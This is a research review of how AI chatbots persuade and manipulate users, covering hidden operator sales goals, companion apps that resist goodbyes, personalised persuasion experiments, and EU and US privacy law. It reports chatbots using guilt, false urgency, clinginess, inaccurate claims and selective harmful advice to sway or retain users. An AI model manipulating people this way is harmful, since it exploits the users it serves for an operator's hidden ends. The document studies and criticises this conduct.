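For investments, both versions of Gemini were far more effective than the cards, and the instruction to manipulate made no significant difference to how many people switched. Results were similar for public policy, where 45.7% switched sides after talking to the version with only a goal, compared with 31.5% after reading the cards. But although more people changed their opinion, neither version significantly increased donations to a group that supported the participant's final view.

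For supplements, however, the version with only a goal did no better than the cards, and participants found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on this subject. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safety limits on health may have made it less flexible in conversation. The cards may also have been more convincing here because they looked like reviews from other users.

The researchers had another model check Gemini's replies on public policy for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version with instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the version without them, but the two versions were about equally effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, and casting doubt on other sources of information with more. These links are tentative because the researchers didn't adjust for the number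 of comparisons they made. The checking model was also unreliable on hard cases, where it agreed with human judges only 57% of the time.

A rule against guilt trips and false urgency would therefore leave much of an operator's influence in place. A sales target in the hidden instructions may be enough to sway people. It is less clear how much of this influence was manipulation. People may have switched because they heard good arguments, which is why the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The main reason to call it manipulation here is that the goal was hidden.

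Unlike the book experiment, the comparison with cards had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot, so some of the effect may come from conversation itself. People who could ask questions about the funds may have understood them better. The outcomes were harmless by design, and neither fund was known to be the worse choice. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an effect measured in one country may not hold in another.

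### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

An operator might want to steer people into staying longer, whether or not they buy anything. Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters, and many earn money from advertising or subscriptions. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye.

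The researchers first tested how six commercial chatbot apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye, and repeated this 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers classed 59.0% of the replies to the goodbye as emotionally manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57.0% on Talkie, 31.0% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. They found none on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing.

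These replies came from services that people use, so the audit is stronger evidence of current practice than a test of a laboratory chatbot would be. It doesn't show that the operators asked for this behaviour. Several of the apps offer huge numbers of characters, many of them written by users, and a model playing a jealous boyfriend may become clingy without any instruction to keep people online. The results from Flourish show that a companion app can avoid such replies. The simulated users had new accounts or fresh conversations, so the replies didn't depend on stored personal data.

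De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 Americans talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a similar exchange, with a slightly more neutral version of the polite farewell, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

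| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
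| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than the polite farewell. The increase is up to 14 times according to the paper's abstract, and the message counts in the table give a ratio of nearly 16. People who received the polite farewell wrote almost nothing more, so even a modest increase produces a large multiple. The most effective reply added about three messages and 82 seconds.

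People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The promise of one more thing made them curious, and some of the other replies made them angry enough to argue. Many were being polite, like the participant who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Among 250 conversations that continued, 42.8% contained a courteous response and 75.4% contained another statement that the person wanted to leave.

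The setting was artificial because the researchers paid participants to talk to an unfamiliar chatbot and told them when to say goodbye. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how someone who has confided in a companion for months would react. A third experiment with 1,160 people found the same effect after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, but both are short. Many conversations also end without a goodbye. In three collections of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, though it was higher among long conversations.

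The two right-hand columns of the table suggest that an operator might keep the replies that hint at something left unsaid, since people stayed longest after these and they had no measurable effect on users' intention to leave. Users who felt trapped or needed by the chatbot said they would be more likely to leave the app, so an operator would have a commercial reason to remove the replies that made them feel that way.

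## Whether personal knowledge makes persuasion stronger

The chatbots in the e-book experiment had no information about their customers when a chat began, yet people chose sponsored books about three times as often as chance would predict. Operators can therefore steer people without any stored personal data. Stored conversations make steering more dangerous only if they help an operator influence someone more than it could influence a stranger. Fitting wording or arguments to facts about an individual is called "personalised persuasion", and experiments have produced conflicting results on how much it adds.

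### How to measure what the data add

To find out what personal data are worth to a persuader, researchers need two randomly chosen groups of people who talk to the same model with the same goal. The model receives facts about each person in one group and none in the other. The value of the data is then

(average effect with the facts) − (average effect without them).

Suppose 30% of people would book a certain hotel without talking to a chatbot, 46% would after talking to one with no data about them, and 50% would after talking to one with access to their past chats. The second chatbot raises the booking rate by 20 percentage points, but only 4 of those come from the personal data.

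Many published figures come from other comparisons. Some researchers compare a personalised message with no message at all. In the hotel example, that comparison would give 20 points. Others compare it with a message written for the opposite kind of person. An extravert may then prefer the ad for extraverts only because the ad for introverts puts them off. For this reason, some experiments include both a generic message and one based on false facts about the person.

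### Debates with GPT-4

The best-known evidence for a large effect is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side for about ten minutes, against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

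GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who had no facts. This figure, the one usually quoted, combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of the data. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could be due to chance. The ratio of the two results is 1.812/1.219 ≈ 1.49, so the facts themselves raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%.

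*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) confuses the two comparisons by citing the 81.2% as the gain from personal data. Its experiment personalised every persuasive message, so it can't show what the data added.

Odds are also easy to mistake for percentages. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p). If 30% of people end a debate agreeing with their human opponent, the odds of agreement are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives about 0.78, which converts back to 0.78/1.78, or about 44%. In this case, an 81.2% increase in the odds raises the share who agree by about 14 percentage points. The table repeats the calculation for three invented starting points.

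| Agree after debating a human | After GPT-4 without facts | After GPT-4 with facts | Value of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 2.7 points |
| 30% | 34.3% | 43.7% | 9.4 points |
| 50% | 54.9% | 64.4% | 9.5 points |

Salvi and colleagues also report that, excluding ties, GPT-4 with personal facts about its opponent was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. This is the same result in another form, and it doesn't mean that 64.4% of people changed their minds.

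Even 9 points would be a large benefit from six facts that many companies could buy or guess. But the true benefit may well be lower. Only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and the difference between the versions was barely significant (P = 0.04). Small experiments that barely reach significance tend to overestimate effects, because a smaller estimate from the same number of people would not have been significant.

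It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the facts. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them, and they suspect that the difference lay in which issues it raised. Human opponents who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't, though they had only a few minutes to use them.

### Ads matched to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested messages matched to people's personality instead of demographic facts. In seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, OpenAI's models wrote messages for particular kinds of people, such as an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Of the 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Extraverts generally preferred the messages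 for extraverts, and people open to new experiences preferred those written for them, but matching never worked for agreeableness.

Most of these studies compared messages written for different personalities with each other, so they can't show whether a matched ad works better than a generic one. The last study can, because it compared matched ads with generic ones for the same products. ChatGPT wrote each of 297 people an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both fitted to the person's most distinctive trait. For instance, someone careless about planning read that they could sleep in and forget about schedules.

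People who first saw the personalised Rome ad said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw the generic one. When the same people rated both ads, the average difference fell to $58. For the sneakers, the differences were about $5 and $2, and neither was significant. These amounts were hypothetical, and participants chose them on a slider that went up to $2,000 for the trip. The $117 estimate is also imprecise, since the range of plausible values begins just above zero.

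The personality scores came from questionnaires that participants had filled in months earlier. An operator would usually have to infer the scores from chats, which is much less accurate, so this method might work less well for operators.

In one part of the research, Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads, and others that it had also tailored the ads to different personalities. Neither disclosure significantly weakened participants' preference for ads that matched their personality.

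*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a similar preference for political messages. In two rounds, with 440 and 804 people, participants rated real Facebook ads as more persuasive when the text matched their level of openness to experience. But people can rate an ad as persuasive without being persuaded by it. According to the research overview in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), varying a chatbot's emotional language and personality in experiments with conversations about charity changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their decisions to donate.

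*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) measured persuasion by donations in two studies. Personalised appeals brought in more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both. An operator that guesses wrongly about its users could therefore persuade fewer of them than if it had used generic appeals.

### Political messages that gained nothing

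Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran a much larger test and found no benefit from targeting. They had GPT-4 write 200-word arguments on four political issues for 8,587 Americans. For the generic version, they asked GPT-4 for the best argument for anyone. For the targeted version, they gave it one to nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion, occupation and party. Another group read arguments targeted at facts that weren't true of them. The table shows how far each kind of message moved support, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

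| Issue | Generic | Targeted with true facts | Targeted with false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the targeted messages did no better than the generic ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Each additional fact changed the effect by 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

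Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups believe, or treated all Democrats, for example, as alike and written something that readers found stereotyped. If so, a better model or more specific information could change the result. Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into the experiment, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that it doesn't show that personalisation fails.

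In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that neither targeted nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message on controversial issues in the United States.

### The largest test of conversations

A model that sends a single message has only one chance to use personal information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whole conversations with tens of thousands of people in the UK, and provides the most precise comparison available of persuasion with and without personal information. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

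The researchers tried personalisation in three ways. The simplest gave the model the person's opinion and their own explanation of it. The other two also used nine facts about the person, including age, gender, party and trust in AI. One trained the model on personalised conversations, and the other had a second model use the facts to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. This was a small part of the total effect, since the typical conversation moved people by 9.4 points.

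Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Facts about the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

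The most persuasive chatbots filled their replies with information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion, so knowing about the person made about as much difference as one or two extra claims. Much of that information was wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

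Hackenburg and colleagues also tested moral reframing, in which the model connects a policy to the person's own moral values. It worked worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. This is some evidence against the theory that persuaders succeed by finding someone's deepest values, at least in politics.

The very large experiment found a smaller effect than the small one by Salvi and colleagues, and it deserves more weight, especially because its chatbots had more turns in which to use the facts, about seven on average compared with three in the debates. Personal data could still matter a great deal to a few people, because an average can hide such effects, and the result doesn't prove that Salvi and colleagues were wrong about their debates.

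### Voters in Poland

In both of these experiments, the chatbot that was given no personal facts could still learn about people as they talked. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the Polish presidential election of May 2025, they had 2,118 people talk to a chatbot that promoted either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

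The standard chatbot received the person's voting plans, the issue they cared about most and their reasons in their own words. A second version received none of this and was told not to respond to the person's concerns, arguments or questions, or adjust its tone. It could briefly acknowledge each message but then had to return to reasons that would suit anyone. A third version could personalise but couldn't use facts or evidence.

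The effect was measured as the gap in candidate preference, on a scale of 0 to 100, between people who had talked to the two candidates' chatbots. The gap was 9.9 points with the standard chatbot, or about 5 points of movement in each direction. It was 8.4 points without personalisation and 2.2 points without facts. Science in Poland reports that removing facts also cut the effect by more than half in a similar experiment before the Canadian election.

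The drop of 1.6 points without personalisation wasn't statistically significant, and the margin of error runs from a drop of 6.0 points to a rise of 2.9. The experiment shows that a chatbot can persuade voters while using almost nothing they say, but it is too small to rule out that personalisation makes it more persuasive.

One other result does favour personalisation. Trzaskowski's supporters became more likely to say they would vote after talking to the standard chatbot that supported him, but the effect disappeared when the chatbot couldn't personalise. Nawrocki's supporters showed no such pattern, so the result could be a fluke. It's also possible that personalisation does more to motivate people than to change their minds. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might differ in a real campaign.

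### Why the results conflict

Averaging the experiments can't settle the disagreement yet. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation. In November 2026, *Sensed but Not Told* still described the findings as divided. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

Most experiments used demographic facts, which are a poor guide to what would persuade a particular person. Two 45-year-old Catholic nurses may disagree about almost everything. A chat history could reveal that one of them is afraid of losing her house, which would be far more useful for selling her a loan. But richer data don't necessarily help. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models each person's own explanation of an opinion, which is much more specific than age or religion, and still found only a small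 benefit. Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a full personality profile in a trial run, but dropped the approach because it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a coherent ad.

The same evidence can persuade people on both sides of a political debate. Products leave more room for personal appeals because people want different things from them. A weekend in Rome can mean museums, nightlife or lying in bed, and an ad can leave out whatever the customer wouldn't enjoy. Sneakers offer fewer possibilities, which may be why personalisation made less difference for them. If so, the political experiments probably underestimate how useful personal data would be to a company that sells holidays or insurance. But the evidence is thin because it covers only two products and hypothetical spending.

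Nearly all these tests used one message or one short conversation. But some people talk to the same chatbot for months, and it may learn which arguments they accept and when they give in. They may also come to trust it. The effects might add up, or people might learn to ignore a chatbot that keeps recommending the same brand. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the change in people's opinions remained a month after a single conversation with GPT-4o, but they didn't test repeated conversations.

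A "generic" chatbot, with no stored facts about a person, can still respond to whatever that person tells it. Someone who writes "I'd love to, but I'm broke" has given it the most useful fact for its next reply. After a few messages, people may be getting personalised persuasion whether or not their chatbot started with stored data. Comparing the two groups then measures only what the stored data add to what people have just said. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences in each of three stages, so it had little time to learn about its opponent. This may partly explain why the six facts seemed so valuable.

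If stored facts add little because people reveal the same things during the chat, deleting an old chat history would protect their privacy less than they might expect. A user who turns memory off and then explains her debts to the chatbot has given it the information again. Jiang and colleagues found that many models turn a customer's money worries into a sales argument. The models did not need stored data for this, because the customer had mentioned the worry in the same message.

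### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here gave a persuasive chatbot people's real chat histories and measured whether it changed their choices. Jain and colleagues came closest by giving models two weeks of students' real conversations, but they measured flattery and how closely the models' political explanations matched the students' views. They didn't try to sell the students anything or change their opinions.

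A suitable experiment could ask people to request and donate their own chat histories, as the ChatGPT users in Karnam and colleagues' study did. Each person would discuss a real purchase with a chatbot that had a hidden goal. The chatbot would have that person's history in one group, a stranger's in another and none in a third. Comparing the first two groups would show whether any gain in persuasion came from accurate knowledge of the person or just from having more text.

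The researchers would also need groups whose chatbot had the same histories but no hidden goal. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the histories made the chatbot more manipulative or just better at finding suitable products. Afterwards they could tell participants how the recommendation came about and let them choose again.

Such an experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

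n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who choose the promoted product without and with the history. If the history raised the share from 60% to 65%, each group would need about 1,470 people. If it raised the share by only one point, each would need about 37,500. Zaman and Garimella's collection of 1,057 complete histories, one of the larger ones available to researchers, would not fill a single group.

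An operator already has its users' chat histories, so it wouldn't need volunteers to send them in. It could switch memory off for a random selection of users and compare what the two groups bought. Outsiders would learn the result only if the company published it.

### Whom to approach, when, and at what price

A profile can help a persuader even if it never changes the wording of a message, because an operator could use it to decide who receives a sales pitch. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations moved participants by 9.4 points on average, but moved those who had disagreed beforehand by 15.2. Someone who knew in advance who disagreed could gain 5.8 points per conversation by talking only to them, more than ten times what personalised arguments added. Part of this difference arises because people who already agree have little room to move.

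An operator doesn't need to choose its targets to save effort, because it is already talking to all its users and an extra reply costs very little. It may still want to choose them to avoid getting caught or annoying people who won't buy. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that similarly learned to give harmful advice mostly to the few simulated users who rewarded it.

Timing could matter as much. An ad for a laptop is worth more on the day someone's old one breaks, and a person may agree to an expensive loan on the evening before the rent is due. Conversations with a chatbot often reveal such moments as they happen. None of the studies described here varied the timing of a pitch, so they provide no estimate of how much an operator would gain from timing it well.

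The same knowledge could help a seller set prices. Suppose two people want the same tent, and one would pay up to $250 and the other up to $450. A shop that has to charge everyone the same price does best at $250, where it sells two tents and takes in $500. If it knows what each person would pay, it can charge the second $450 and take in $700. The second customer then pays $200 more without being persuaded of anything.

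A chatbot operator usually doesn't set prices, but it could tell a seller the most a customer would pay, or show that customer only the more expensive options. Matz and colleagues imagined a company asking a model for a toothpaste ad aimed at a man "who is likely to pay up to $6". None of the experiments here tested setting prices based on a person's chats. The closest result is from Wu and colleagues' simulated bookings, where models recommended the more expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off.

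## Privacy law applied to chatbot conversations

Privacy law partly determines whether an operator may use a conversation to choose ads, customers or prices. In the European Union, a single statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers nearly every company that handles information about people there. In the United States, the rules depend on the state, the kind of company and what the company has promised.

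### One conversation about an illness

Suppose a woman in Lyon uses ChatGPT's free plan. She writes that a neurologist has just told her she has multiple sclerosis, and asks about the side effects of a drug. She adds that her employer doesn't know and that her sister also has the disease. All of this is personal data, including what she says about her sister. OpenAI's Irish company is the "controller", which makes it legally responsible for what happens to the data.

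A controller needs a legal basis for each purpose, and the GDPR offers six. Three matter most here:

- **Contract** covers what the company must do to deliver the service she asked for.
- **Consent** covers a use she has freely and specifically agreed to, and she can withdraw it.
- **Legitimate interests** cover the company's own aims, if it needs the data for them and her interests don't outweigh them.

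OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated August 24, assigns a basis to each use.

| Use of the conversation | Basis OpenAI relies on |
|---|---|
| Answering her question | Contract |
| Choosing an ad from the current chat | Legitimate interests |
| Choosing an ad with the help of past chats | Consent |
| Giving advertisers total views and clicks | Legitimate interests |
| Training models, unless she turns this off | Legitimate interests |

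Her diagnosis is special category data, so OpenAI also needs one of a short list of exceptions to the general ban on processing such data. Legitimate interests are not on that list. Explicit consent is the exception that best fits a chatbot, but OpenAI's table of legal bases has no separate entry for health data. Typing the diagnosis deliberately is not the same as expressly agreeing to a particular use of it.

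The GDPR's special protection for sensitive data also covers information that reveals sensitive facts indirectly. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection applies to data from which someone could infer a person's sexual orientation. In 2024, it ruled that an online order for medicine is health data even if the medicine needs no prescription. A question to a chatbot about a medicine would therefore probably count as health data too, even if the user never named the disease.

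Two principles limit what OpenAI can do with the conversation later. Under purpose limitation, a company may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Authorities judge compatibility by how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data is and what the reuse could do to the person. Selling her diagnosis to an insurer would clearly be incompatible. Data minimisation means using only the data a purpose requires. In a 2024 case against Meta, the Court of Justice held that a social network can't target ads using all the data it has collected, without limits on time or type of data.

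She also has the right to a copy of her data, which should include ChatGPT's notes and conclusions about her as well as her own words. Her right to move data to another service doesn't cover those conclusions. She can have the conversation erased unless an exception applies, such as when it is needed for a legal claim. Her sister has the same rights but may never learn that the conversation exists.

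Finally, she can object to processing that OpenAI bases on legitimate interests, and OpenAI must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Her right to object to direct marketing is absolute, and it covers profiling for that purpose, which is the automated use of her data to assess her interests or behaviour. It is less clear whether an ad chosen only from the current chat counts as direct marketing. If it does, she could refuse such ads without paying or accepting lower message limits.

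### Why consent to a chat doesn't cover later uses

Starting a conversation to get an answer doesn't mean the woman has agreed to let OpenAI use her illness to choose ads next month. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific, informed and given by a clear action, so continuing to use the chatbot after a policy change isn't enough. Consent also covers only what the company explained, so someone who accepts "more relevant ads" hasn't agreed to let a sponsor's sales agent exploit her fear of losing her job.

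Consent must also be freely given. In April 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, said that large platforms usually can't obtain valid consent if people's only choices are to pay or to accept ads based on their behaviour.

OpenAI's European design avoids that problem. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) distinguishes three versions of the free service: personalised ads, generic ads, and no ads with extra restrictions. Users who refuse personalisation get generic ads and keep the normal free plan. Since users lose little by refusing, their consent would be easier to defend.

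### ChatGPT's ads in Europe

OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* on August 18, 2026, that ads would reach 31 European countries the following week. These ads are generic, and according to Pogorelec, OpenAI will ask users to opt in before it personalises them.

Personalised ads had not begun in the EU by December 6, when Zoltan checked the companies' own pages for *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (2026). OpenAI's policy therefore describes a use of past chats that the company has prepared for but not yet introduced there. OpenAI's announced exclusion covers the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland. It doesn't name the UK, although British users come under the same privacy policy.

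The legal basis for OpenAI's generic ads is open to challenge. In OpenAI's favour, the ads rely on little beyond the current chat, a location, the time of day and the type of device, and the user can usually see why an ad appeared. But in 2023 the Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Meta, holding that people don't reasonably expect a social network to use their data for personalised ads without consent, even if the service is free. Meta had combined data from many websites and apps, which goes much further than reading one chat, though a chat can be far more intimate than a list of websites. Cornelißen notes that no authority or court has yet assessed OpenAI's reasoning.

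The woman's illness makes this harder. OpenAI promises not to place ads near conversations about personal health, and the GDPR may require the same, since legitimate interests alone can't justify using health data. But the system has to detect that she is ill before it can withhold an ad, and detecting her illness is itself a use of health data, though it protects her.

Her later conversations are a bigger problem. If she asks the next day for a holiday "somewhere not too hot", because heat makes her symptoms worse, a personalised ad could draw on the diagnosis as well, unless OpenAI filters it out. The 2023 ruling matters here too, because the court said that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set. Chat histories are often mixed in this way.

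OpenAI's data protection contract with advertisers, the *Ad Tools DPA*, makes advertisers responsible for obtaining any consent needed for the customer data they send to OpenAI. They must also leave out people who have objected. The contract doesn't guarantee that advertisers do either. In a test of American telehealth sites, Zoltan found that OpenAI's tracking pixel sent the company the full web address of a page about erectile dysfunction.

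### Training and the board's 2024 opinion

In December 2024 the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. It covers three main questions.

The GDPR can still apply to a finished model. The European Data Protection Board considers a model anonymous only if the chance of getting someone's personal data out of it is insignificant, whether by a deliberate attack or an ordinary question. The board rejected, as a general rule, the argument developers sometimes make that a model holds only numbers and no personal data.

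The board also accepted that legitimate interests can justify training. The developer has to name a lawful aim, show that it can't reasonably achieve that aim with less personal data, and weigh the aim against people's interests and expectations. A clear notice and an easy way to object count in the developer's favour.

If a model was trained unlawfully, using it later can also be unlawful, unless the model is truly anonymous. If later use were always lawful, a company could break the rules once and profit from the model indefinitely.

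The opinion is less useful for the conversation in Lyon because the board expressly left out special category data, compatibility between purposes, and automated decisions, including profiling. These issues matter most when an operator wants to use someone's illness to influence her.

### What regulators have done

European authorities have intervened several times, but few of their formal penalties have lasted.

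| Authority and date | Company | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, November 2024 | OpenAI | €15 million fine and a six-month public information campaign | Court annulled the decision in March 2026 |
| Italy, April 2025 | Luka, maker of Replika | €5 million fine and an order to comply | Authority reserved a further inquiry |
| Italy, 2025 | DeepSeek | Ban on the Chinese chatbot | Still in force in March 2026 |
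| Ireland, June 2024 | Meta | Agreed pause in training on public posts | Training resumed in May 2025 with new safeguards |
| Ireland, August 2024 | X | Court application to stop Grok's training on public posts | X agreed to stop permanently |

Italy's case against OpenAI began with news reports of the March 2023 bug that exposed conversation titles, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The Garante, Italy's privacy authority, temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. It later found that OpenAI had not reported the breach to the Garante and had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before training began. The Garante also objected to the privacy notice, the lack of age checks and OpenAI's failure to run an information campaign it had ordered in 2023.

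On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision without considering whether any of these findings were right. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main office. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish office on February 15, 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had formally opened its case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then. The court disagreed, ruling that the case belonged to the authority that was competent when the final decision came, in November 2024, and that the Garante should therefore have sent it to Ireland.

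*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, finds this reasoning unpersuasive and suggests the question may belong before the Court of Justice. It also warns of an enforcement gap for services that launch before they have an EU office. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) says the outcome was procedural but in practice amounted to a defeat on the merits. When the ruling came out, the Garante said it needed to see the court's reasoning before deciding whether to appeal. It is unclear whether it has since appealed.

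Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the 2023 ban led to a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training, and age checks for ChatGPT within weeks. It found no other final decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch as of March 2026.

The Replika case bears more directly on concerns about intimate disclosure, because Replika is a companion chatbot. The Garante faulted the app's legal basis, privacy notice and protection of children. IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* explains that the notice was available only in English and that users could enter an adult age to gain access, then change it. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix the notice and the age check. It also reserved the right to examine separately the legal bases throughout the underlying AI system's life cycle, according to EDPB's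 *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”*. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, ranks the penalty 74th of 3,051.

The Garante has since issued a formal warning to people who use services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to make realistic fake images or recordings of others (Garante Privacy, 2026). None of these cases tested whether an operator may use someone's conversations to persuade that person.

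### Proposed changes to EU law

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information one company could link to a person might no longer have counted as personal when held by another company that couldn't. This could have affected chats with the names removed, which often still identify the writer.

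The member states rejected that change and kept the existing definition in their position, which the Council of the EU announced on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position adds standards for pseudonymised data, where a code replaces the name. The position would also clarify the legal basis for training AI on personal data and allow some use of sensitive data in training, with safeguards. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) criticises the position as more AI training and less data protection.

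These changes are still proposals. As of late October, the European Parliament had not settled its position, and final negotiations can't start until it does. The changes would probably help operators defend using personal data for training more than using it for advertising. A legal basis for training a model would still not permit an operator to use a woman's diagnosis to sell to her.

### The United States

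The US has no general federal privacy statute, so a company can usually use a conversation in any way that no specific law forbids. About twenty states have passed general privacy laws.

California's Consumer Privacy Act, the best known US state privacy law, lets residents see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them. It explicitly covers search history and the inferences a company draws to build a profile. Since 2025 it has also stated that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of reproducing it. The Act applies only to businesses that are above certain sizes or trade heavily in data, so a small chatbot company may be exempt.

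The biggest difference from Europe is that the company generally doesn't need a legal basis or prior consent. Residents have to opt out, and their main opt-out right covers the "sale" of data and its "sharing" for advertising. Zoltan points out that OpenAI puts quotation marks around "sell" when it says it doesn't sell personal data, because the word has a legal definition. OpenAI does share limited information with marketing partners, which a spokesperson said could include cookie or device identifiers but not conversations.

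The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents refuse the sharing of their data for ads based on their activity across different businesses. An ad shown in ChatGPT and based on a conversation there appears to fall outside that rule, however personal the conversation was. Residents can also limit some uses of sensitive data, including health data, but both protections apply only if they ask. They can sue a company themselves only over certain data breaches, and otherwise depend on the state to enforce the law.

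The Act also contains a purpose limitation rule, which the state sometimes enforces. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle claims by California's attorney general, who alleged that it had shared the titles of articles people read with advertisers, including titles that suggested a diagnosis. Jazlan and colleagues found that some chatbots send outside companies conversation titles that are just as revealing.

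The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 BetterHelp, an online counselling service, agreed to pay $7.8 million over allegations that it had promised to keep health data private and then shared it with companies such as Facebook for advertising. An operator that secretly broke a promise to keep chats from advertisers could face a similar case. The FTC has also warned AI companies against quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of data. A deception case is strongest when a company has broken an explicit promise, and is harder to make against one that openly describes an intrusive practice.

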